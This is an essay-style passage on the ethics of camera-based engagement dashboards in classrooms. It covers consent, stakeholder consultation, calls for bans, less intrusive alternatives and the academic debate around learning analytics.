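Jin, Echeverria and colleagues (2024), in *FATE in MMLA*, interviewed 14 students from the same nursing programme who had used the charts to reflect on their teamwork. One topic was opt-out consent, in which a project gives people an explanation and includes everyone who does not withdraw. People often do not read long explanations, so a student who does not withdraw may simply never have opened the document.

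Jin and colleagues want projects to treat consent as something continuous and measurable instead of a single yes or no. A project could measure understanding, for example. Alwahaby, Cukurova and colleagues (2021) mention such a test in *The evidence of impact and ethical considerations of Multimodal Learning Analytics*. Beardsley and co-authors wrote questions to check whether people understood the consent form for a study using sensors, and examined how the test affected understanding and enrolment. A project that uses such a test has to accept that some people may decline to take part once they understand the form.

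In *Ethical Considerations and Student Perceptions of Engagement Data in Learning Analytics*, Karimov, Saarela and colleagues surveyed 108 people with experience of online courses, recruited mainly through two institutions that use engagement data heavily. Forty-two said their learning platform had not told them how it would collect and use such data, and almost three-quarters of those 42 would have liked to know. Karimov and colleagues also point out that if students from minority groups are more reluctant to share data, models trained on everyone else's data will represent them less well.

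Consent also has to allow for people who change their minds. *Towards an Operational Responsible AI Framework for Learning Analytics in Higher Education* (2024) recommends that universities settle their consent procedure early, so that the software can handle changed preferences, and explain what will happen if a student withdraws. Support for withdrawal is difficult to add later. If a dashboard has averaged 30 students' scores and deleted the originals, nobody can remove one student's score from the average. Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues suggest that designers let users tell a system to forget some or all of their data once teachers and students have finished using it.

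### The people behind TEACHActive

Baran and colleagues mapped the stakeholders of TEACHActive, the dashboard for instructors at Iowa State University. They counted anyone who could affect the project or be affected by it, and sorted these people into three groups by how closely they were involved.

| Group | Members | Relation to the project |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Instructors, researchers, interface designers, software developers | Made decisions about design and implementation |
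| Primary | System administrator, audiovisual department, classroom scheduling unit, ethics board administrators, the EduSense team | Directly affected the system |
| Secondary | External evaluators, the participating instructors' students, other engineering staff | Felt the effects of the other groups' work indirectly |

The team first interviewed instructors about what they needed. It used the interviews to write personas, profiles of imaginary users with typical goals and frustrations. The designers then drew mock-ups of the screens and walked instructors through them, asking how they expected to use each feature in their teaching. They also ran user tests. Researchers and instructors settled design questions by agreement, and the team kept meeting instructors regularly to collect feedback for the next version.

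Much of the other work was negotiation inside the university. The ethics board worked with the researchers on protecting instructors and students, and the team looked for classrooms only after meeting the criteria for ethical data collection. EduSense needed a wide, rectangular room for no more than 60 people. When an interested instructor taught in an unsuitable room, the team sometimes arranged a different one and had cameras installed there. The instructor had volunteered for this, but the students had to move too.

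"Indirectly" is an odd description of the recorded students, because the cameras filmed them in every monitored session. Because they were in the secondary group, they had little influence on the design. Baran and colleagues report that all stakeholders helped to evaluate the system and could give feedback, but the interviews, walkthroughs and user tests they describe involved instructors. Students' interests reached the designers mainly through the ethics board and whatever instructors thought to mention. An ethics board decides whether a study treats its participants properly and can insist on safeguards, but it does not usually ask students whether they want their lecturer to have the dashboard.

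The choice is partly defensible because only instructors would use the screen, and much of it concerned their own behaviour. Students could still have improved the screen, for example by questioning how well a count of raised hands measures engagement, as American undergraduates did when other researchers asked them. Baran and colleagues list representation among the project's difficulties, since identifying every group did not guarantee that each one took part or that the team met its needs. They add that consultation takes staff time and money, which a research budget may not cover.

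### Who takes part in design, and how

TEACHActive is typical of the field in consulting teachers more closely than students. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (Alfredo, Echeverria and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 108 studies published since 2012. It distinguished active participants, who influenced the design, from passive ones, who gave opinions or tried out a system but had little effect on the result. Students took part in 71 per cent of the studies and teachers in 59 per cent, but students had an active role in only 19 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for teachers.

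Studies often combined several methods, and the methods differ in how much they let participants change.

| Method | What participants do | Share of the 108 studies |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Describe their needs or react to a design | 52% |
| Questionnaires | Rate a system, usually after trying it | 47% |
| Co-design | Work out the design together with researchers, often in workshops | 28% |
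| Prototype validation | Try an early version so that designers can correct it | 26% |
| Storyboards | React to short comic strips about imagined uses | 4% |

A storyboard costs little and can show a use that nobody has built yet, so people can object before anyone has spent much money, but they have to imagine how the system would feel. In a pilot with feedback, a working version runs in real classes, so people have something concrete to judge. By then, the team has usually bought the equipment and written the software, which gives it a strong reason to continue.

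Most consultation happens after the main decisions. Only 18 per cent of the studies involved people in planning, when a team decides what problem to solve, and 56 per cent involved them in evaluation. Evaluation was the only stage where passive participation was more common than active participation. Alfredo and colleagues conclude that researchers tend not to use the results to improve the design. Only 9 per cent followed a system after launch, when a school might start using the data for something new.

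Privacy came up in 18 per cent of the studies, and only four discussed monitoring and surveillance. In one, students used a tool that monitored their online group meetings. About half felt more motivated to contribute, and the other half felt intense pressure. The review covers all kinds of educational software, not just cameras, and many of the tools collect less sensitive data than video. But Alfredo and colleagues included only studies that involved teachers, students or other stakeholders, so these figures describe only research that already consults people.

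The findings are similar for research that uses sensors. Alwahaby and colleagues examined 100 studies in multimodal learning analytics and found that researchers rarely addressed ethics. According to Jin and colleagues, the studies that mentioned privacy or consent did so briefly, in an introduction or discussion, and none made ethics its main subject. Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues add that most published studies report obtaining informed consent, but they found none that explained how. Their own paper describes using printed forms, videos and short talks.

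Alwahaby and colleagues also found only weak evidence that these systems improve learning in real settings. They argue that it may be unethical to put a tool into schools if it has no promising evidence of benefit and does not keep risks to a minimum. Weak evidence also makes it harder to obtain consent honestly, because researchers can tell students little about the likely benefits. *The ethical implications of using Multimodal Learning Analytics*, a later thesis from University College London, responds to the neglect of ethics with a framework for researchers and practitioners.

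### When consultation changes a system

Consultation has improved several systems. At Monash, four senior teachers chose the educational goal of better feedback after each exercise and helped design all three charts. They also told the researchers which plans would not work in class. One researcher rewrote the algorithm that detected which tasks students put first, after teachers explained small changes in the lesson that had distorted its results. Students had less say, although the 20 the team interviewed in 2021 saw early versions of the charts made from their own data.

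Alfredo and colleagues describe a project in which researchers redesigned a dashboard based on several rounds of feedback from teachers. In another project, students could correct labels that the software had wrongly assigned, an option that few camera systems offer.

Consultation can also push a system towards more monitoring. Jiang and colleagues followed published ethical principles and used students' photographs only to show names. When they asked the two lecturers in the trial for improvements, one wanted a reminder when the percentage of "head-down" students rose. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the system might later analyse such patterns after a lecture, to show where students needed a pause or a question. A tool for showing names would then also measure something like the heads-up rate, and students who had agreed to the display of their names would have to decide again whether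 to consent. The lecturers asked for what would be useful to them, which is a good reason to ask students what improvements they want too.

Published cases of a research team abandoning a classroom system because students objected are hard to find. The clearest example of consultation stopping cameras comes from outside research. At Leiden University, the University Council had a formal role in the decision, and students had already protested.

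### Consultation as a way of winning acceptance

Critics of consultation suspect that it is sometimes meant to win acceptance for a decision an institution or research team has already made. Some of the researchers' own explanations support this suspicion. Baran and colleagues call stakeholder engagement critical to ensuring that users adopt a system, as well as to dealing with privacy and ethics. Jiang and colleagues hope that their safeguards will give hesitant students time to "gradually learn and appreciate the system before they accept and participate in it". That sentence doesn't account for students who learn about the system and still don't want it.

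The Monash teachers' proposal is open to the same criticism. They made it while discussing how to improve consent after a year in which fewer students had agreed, and it would have reduced what students could refuse. The teachers had sincere reasons, since they had seen the charts help their students. But they had spent two years helping to build the system, so they were not neutral judges of whether a class should use it.

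Researchers reply that people cannot judge an unfamiliar technology in the abstract. The lead teacher at Monash said that she "had to see it and be part of it" before she could understand the project. In the trial by Jiang and colleagues, students' attitudes to the system improved significantly over four weeks, and some who had disliked facial recognition said they could see no harm in this use of it. But the surveys were anonymous, with 105 usable responses before the trial and 126 after it, so the researchers could not check whether the same people had changed their minds. The trial also had no comparison class.

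Researchers also argue that involving users makes systems better and safer, whether or not it makes people more willing to accept them. Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues credit teachers and students with identifying practical problems that would otherwise have undermined the project. Alfredo and colleagues accept much of the criticism and want researchers to involve people at every stage of design. They particularly want students to help decide how much a system should do automatically and how much people should control.

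Earlier involvement would answer the objection only if the people consulted could change the outcome. A team could ask students before it applies for funding or buys cameras, tell them which decisions are still open, and publish what it changed. It could also agree beforehand what refusal rate would end the project. At Monash, consent fell in the second year despite close work with teachers, which suggests that consulting teachers does not guarantee students' consent. The students could express their doubts because the team had asked each of them separately and let them say no.

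## Should these dashboards be used in ordinary teaching?

Even if students consent to being filmed, a school has to ask whether it has a good enough reason to film them. Privacy International's *PI's submission on the right to be safe in education* proposes asking whether an intrusive technology is necessary and whether a less intrusive one could achieve the same purpose. For an engagement dashboard, a school would ask whether anybody needs the information, whether the camera provides it, and whether the school could get it another way.

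People who have studied these systems disagree about whether to use them in ordinary teaching. Some campaigners want a ban. Some researchers would limit the technology to research, while others would use it to give teachers feedback after class. Another group would let students control the sensing.

### Banning the technology

Privacy International wants states to prohibit facial recognition and emotion recognition in education, citing security risks, inaccuracy and discriminatory bias. In a 2024 report on academic freedom, Farida Shaheed, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on the right to education, recommended that states ban facial recognition from educational institutions and refrain from surveillance of staff and students, "whether physical or online". In a 2025 report on safety, to which Privacy International had contributed, she wrote that facial recognition "must be banned in all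 educational settings". Special Rapporteurs are independent experts, and their recommendations do not bind governments.

Shaheed's argument is mainly about trust. She had received reports of cameras in classrooms, some with facial recognition. Schools justified the cameras as a way to prevent abuse, improve security or assess students and staff. She replied that education depends on trust and free expression, and that people can take images out of context to harass teachers and students.

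*The Danger of Facial Recognition in Our Children's Classrooms*, an essay from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, compares schools with workplaces. The Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, put sensors under its journalists' desks and withdrew them after an outcry. Adults who dislike such monitoring can threaten to quit, but children cannot leave school. The essay also questions whether schools should want constant attention at all. People's minds wander unintentionally, and they may be solving a problem or coping with a tedious task when this happens.

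The necessity test supports banning the most intrusive uses. A school needs an attendance record, but a teacher can take attendance without a camera. Emotion labels fail the test even before alternatives are considered, because a student's face is poor evidence of what the student feels.

A ban also does not rely on each school to assess its own system properly. Privacy International's *UN expert recommends ban on facial recognition in schools* reports that 1,667 schools in the Brazilian state of Paraná had adopted facial recognition, and says the authorities did not check whether it made more mistakes about Black children. It adds that if a child's face data leak, the child cannot change their face as they could a password.

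Deciding what to ban is difficult. Prothero (2023) reports in *Does Facial Recognition Technology Make Schools Safer?* that New York was the first American state to ban facial recognition in schools. But a ban on facial recognition does not cover software that counts raised heads without identifying anyone. Shaheed's recommendation against all surveillance would cover that software but, read literally, would also cover a security camera at the school gate.

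Some arguments for banning facial recognition also apply to anonymous systems. Researchers at the University of Michigan warned that the technology would normalise surveillance and narrow the idea of an "acceptable student", according to Biometric Update's *5 reasons why biometric face scanning in schools should be banned*. Measuring a heads-up rate can do both without identifying anyone, because a class scores higher when its students sit in one particular way.

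### Keeping it for research

Sümer and colleagues build engagement classifiers but "strongly oppose any use of such solutions for real-world classroom monitoring". They accept that a live summary of engagement might help teachers, but they object on ethical grounds and because nobody has good data on the side effects, such as whether monitoring harms students' motivation and learning.

The researchers themselves want to study which kinds of teaching keep pupils engaged, which requires data from many lessons. Trained raters are expensive, and it is hard to get them to agree. Researchers cannot ethically send videos of schoolchildren to strangers on a crowdsourcing site for rating. Questionnaires are cheaper, but they depend on pupils answering carefully and understanding what engagement means, which younger children may not do.

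Research passes the necessity test more easily than daily monitoring does. Researchers usually watch recordings of the pupils, so using software instead could expose pupils to fewer people. Sümer and colleagues envisage deleting the video at once and storing only figures for the group. Errors about individuals also matter less in research, because no teacher acts on them. But they can still distort a comparison between teaching methods if the software systematically underestimates engagement under one method, for example by treating note-taking as inattention.

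One objection to restricting the technology to research is that it makes the missing evidence hard to collect, since finding out whether cameras harm motivation over a term would require running them in ordinary lessons for a term. A trial with consent, a comparison group and a fixed end date could do this without committing the school to keeping the cameras.

Existing studies are mostly too small and too short to settle the question. In *Artificial Intelligence in Elementary STEM Education*, Memari and Ruggles (2025) reviewed 258 studies of AI in science, technology, engineering and mathematics lessons for children aged 5 to 12. They rated the evidence for computer vision as "emerging", compared with "strong" for tutoring software. Across all kinds of AI, 45 per cent of the studies lasted less than four weeks and 38 per cent had fewer than 50 participants.

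Restricting the dashboards to research also does not prevent a company from adapting published methods, or open code such as EduSense's, into a product that the researchers oppose.

### Feedback for the teacher after class

The designers of EduSense and TEACHActive intend their systems for ordinary teaching, but to give the instructor private feedback. The strongest argument for this is that expert observers rarely visit, while a system in the room could report on every lesson. A report on the whole class after the lesson also avoids singling out a student in front of classmates.

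The dashboards have a legitimate purpose, but the camera serves only part of it. Many of the more reliable figures, such as how long the lecturer talks, are about the teacher and require little filming of students. With EduSense, a university could install only the camera that faces the teacher.

BOLD's *Capturing how teachers move around the classroom* describes an alternative that tracks the teacher's position. Researchers at Monash University built Moodoo, which uses position data from wearable trackers to measure how teachers use the room, such as how much time they spend near students during practical work compared with a lecture. The researchers have used the results to train novices not to walk around so much that they interrupt students' work. But they have also gathered data for spotting students who are isolated from their classmates, so a system for studying teachers can expand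 to cover students.

Feedback also stops being private if managers can see it. The Monash team notes that employers have already used data from digital learning platforms to evaluate and even fire teachers. Shaheed cites a British study that linked declining academic freedom to universities' digital monitoring of staff's teaching and research. Some universities had used the tools for performance management without lecturers' involvement or consent. A lecturer who expects this will probably teach for the dashboard, as some Chinese lecturers say they do, and the feedback loses its value.

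The teacher also has to be able to use the report. Memari and Ruggles found that teachers felt overwhelmed by complicated dashboards and that simple summaries with clear recommendations worked best. But a simple summary of engagement estimates tends to leave out how uncertain they are.

### What a school could use instead

Teachers already have several ways to find out how a lesson is going, and most collect much less from students than a camera does.

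| Method | What it collects from students | What the teacher can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Short quiz | Answers, which can be anonymous | Whether the class has understood |
| Asking students | Their own account of how well they are following | Where they became lost or bored |
| Visiting observer | Notes on the lesson | How it looked to an experienced colleague |
| Sound-level analysis | How loud the room is | How much time went on lecturing, discussion and silent work |
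| Low-resolution thermal sensor | A coarse map of body heat | How many people are in the room |

A quiz comes closer than a camera to measuring the cognitive part of engagement, because it tests students' understanding. It can improve attention as well as measure it. Szpunar, Khan and Schacter (2013), in *Interpolated memory tests reduce mind wandering and improve learning of online lectures*, showed students a recorded statistics lecture in segments. Students who answered questions after each segment reported mind wandering about half as often as those who did not. They also took more notes and did better on the final test. No published study shows a comparable gain from an engagement camera.

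Quizzes have limits too. Memari and Ruggles found that automated assessment was good at spotting common misconceptions but did poorly on open-ended answers. They also found that it might encourage schools to teach what software can mark. A quiz that records names and counts towards a grade can also put students under pressure, although they at least know what it is testing.

Some camera systems learn to predict how engaged students say they are, which a teacher could find out by asking them. Raca and Dillenbourg, whose work Sümer and colleagues review, asked students to rate their attention about every ten minutes and trained software to predict the ratings from head and body movement. It chose correctly between low, medium and high attention about 62 per cent of the time. By that standard, the camera can at best match the questionnaire, so its advantage is that it does not interrupt the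 class.

Students' reports about themselves can be consistent without being accurate. In a study that Sümer and colleagues describe, people rated their engagement every two minutes during a writing task, and these ratings correlated at .82 with the ones they gave afterwards. But Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues found in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* (2019) that physics students at Harvard learned more in active classes than in polished lectures, but believed they had learned less. A teacher should therefore ask students whether they are following, and use a quiz to find out whether they are learning.

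A visiting colleague understands the context that an engagement percentage leaves out and can discuss the lesson afterwards. But the colleague sees only a few lessons, whereas a camera can cover them all. The colleague may also be the teacher's manager and, like a camera, changes how people behave.

Owens, Seidel and colleagues (2017), in *Classroom sound can be used to classify teaching practices in college science courses*, used the volume of recordings, and how much it varied, to tell when one person was speaking, when many were, and when nobody was. The method was about 90 per cent accurate, and the team applied it to 1,486 class sessions. A device that stored only loudness would keep no record of what was said. Systems that analyse speech can give more specific feedback, as in the Utah trial that improved teachers' questions, but they record what students say, which can be more sensitive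 than where they look.

A thermal sensor with only a few dozen pixels can count people without capturing a face, which would have served the purpose Leiden University gave for its cameras. Such a sensor cannot show where anyone is looking. Sharper thermal cameras can, but they raise many of the same privacy problems as ordinary cameras.

Cameras are easiest to justify in a large lecture hall, where a lecturer may want to know the minute attention fell without interrupting 300 people to ask. Quizzes every 15 minutes would give a rougher answer. The university has to decide whether the extra detail is worth filming all 300 students, given that a drop in measured attention may show only that they had started taking notes.

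### Sensing that students control

Han and colleagues found that students valued targeted help but disliked being watched to get it. They therefore proposed that designers minimise intrusive sensing, let students trigger lightweight help that they can customise, and redesign teachers' interventions so that students keep control. They also proposed giving students private feedback before a teacher gets involved and letting them change their consent as circumstances change.

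A student reading on a laptop might turn on a tool that detects when her eyes have stopped moving along the lines, then ask it to summarize the paragraph she missed. Her teacher would know only if she chose to tell them. This avoids embarrassment and marks for looking attentive, at least as long as the software keeps the data on her device and nobody requires her to share it.

The purpose passes the test easily, since many students want help when they get stuck. The camera is harder to justify, because a student who has decided to ask for help can press a button. The camera adds something only when she hasn't noticed that her attention has drifted. Han and colleagues cite tutoring systems that redirect students in this situation, but say the field still lacks strong evidence and a firm basis in teaching theory.

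If everything is left to the student, those who are struggling may not get help. The teachers consulted by Sen Sharma and colleagues said that when they asked whether everyone was following, mainly the strongest students answered. Struggling students may be just as slow to press a button. Private hints reduce the embarrassment but do not help someone who never opens the tool.

Wall cameras do not fit this approach because one student cannot switch off a camera that films everybody. If the class voted to keep it on, students who voted against it would still be filmed. Following the proposals fully would move sensing to students' own devices and leave very little use for classroom cameras.

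### Is there a duty to use the data?

Some learning analytics researchers argue that an institution can do wrong by ignoring data as well as by misusing them. For example, a university's records may show that a student has stopped logging in and has missed two assignments. Students with this pattern often fail, and a phone call from a tutor might help. A university that knows this and does nothing has let the student down. Slade and Prinsloo's ethical framework includes the same idea. *Ethical Challenges for Learning Analytics* (Ferguson, 2019) discusses six challenges that the field had identified in 2016, including the "duty to act".

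The argument that universities have a duty to use information begins with data they already hold. Learning software produces logs as a by-product, but engagement data don't exist until someone installs a camera, and a duty to use information doesn't automatically include a duty to collect more. A supporter could compare the cameras to medical tests, which doctors sometimes have a duty to run because the illness is serious. That duty depends on an accurate test and a treatment that works, and engagement cameras currently lack both an accurate measure and an effective response.

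Acting on poor data also takes staff away from other work. In a school with 20 classes of 30 running at once, the hypothetical detector that was right 70 per cent of the time would flag about 230 students each lesson, about 145 of whom would be paying attention. Prinsloo and Slade accept in *An elephant in the learning analytics room* (2017) that the obligation to act includes providing the resources for effective help. A school should not use the detector if it cannot follow up that many flags.

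A duty to help individuals also conflicts with the main safeguard that researchers propose, which is to report only class averages. A school cannot tell from an average whom to help, so a school that felt obliged to act would have a reason to switch on individual reports. The duty is easier to defend at class level. If reliable figures showed that students stopped following a lecture at the same point every year, the lecturer ought to change it.

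### Selwyn's critique and the replies

Ferguson was replying to Neil Selwyn, who later wrote the critique of facial recognition in schools with Mark Andrejevic. In 2018 the organisers of the field's main conference invited Selwyn to give a keynote as a critical outsider. He turned the keynote into an article for the *Journal of Learning Analytics*, which published it with four commentaries from researchers in the field.

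In *What's the Problem with Learning Analytics?*, Selwyn (2019) argued that analytics tends to entrench the status quo, take power away from vulnerable groups and subject public education to companies that profit from data. He rejected the idea that analytics is a neutral tool whose effects depend only on how people use it, and he doubted that any amount of data could capture who a student is. He proposed changes including more open applications and real control for users, similar to what Han and colleagues now recommend.

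*Critical Data Studies, Abstraction and Learning Analytics* (Buckingham Shum, 2019) introduces the exchange and summarises the replies. Ferguson and Prinsloo largely agreed that reducing people to numbers loses something important. Carolyn Rosé answered that every discipline simplifies, including those that use interviews, because human attention is limited. Alfred Essa called Selwyn an "educational romantic" and compared his view to a Jorge Luis Borges story about a man who remembers every detail and so cannot generalise. Ferguson added that data can expose inequality as well as entrench it, for example by showing which groups of students an institution is failing.

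Rosé and Essa are right that a simplified measure can be useful, but that does not show that any particular measure is. A quiz score and a heads-up rate both reduce a student to a number, but the quiz score keeps some information about learning, while the heads-up rate mostly records posture. The specific objection to heads-up rates is therefore stronger than Selwyn's objection to data in general.

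Selwyn and Buckingham Shum also disagreed about who should build these systems. Selwyn suggested that academic development was becoming less necessary as companies took over. Buckingham Shum wanted universities to keep building prototypes to counter commercial dashboards with little basis in teaching, and to give the people affected a real say in the design. In his view, treating the technology as inherently destructive would be "a capitulation to the status quo", because it would leave the tools to powerful people who understand less about learning.

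That reply is strongest for software that schools will use anyway, such as learning platforms. It is weaker for classroom cameras, because schools can teach without them and a better prototype may make them look more acceptable. But companies such as Hikvision and Hanwang went ahead without academic approval, and someone independent has to be able to test their products. Sümer and colleagues do this kind of technical work but oppose using such systems in ordinary lessons, so a researcher can accept Buckingham Shum's case for academic prototypes without wanting schools to install them.
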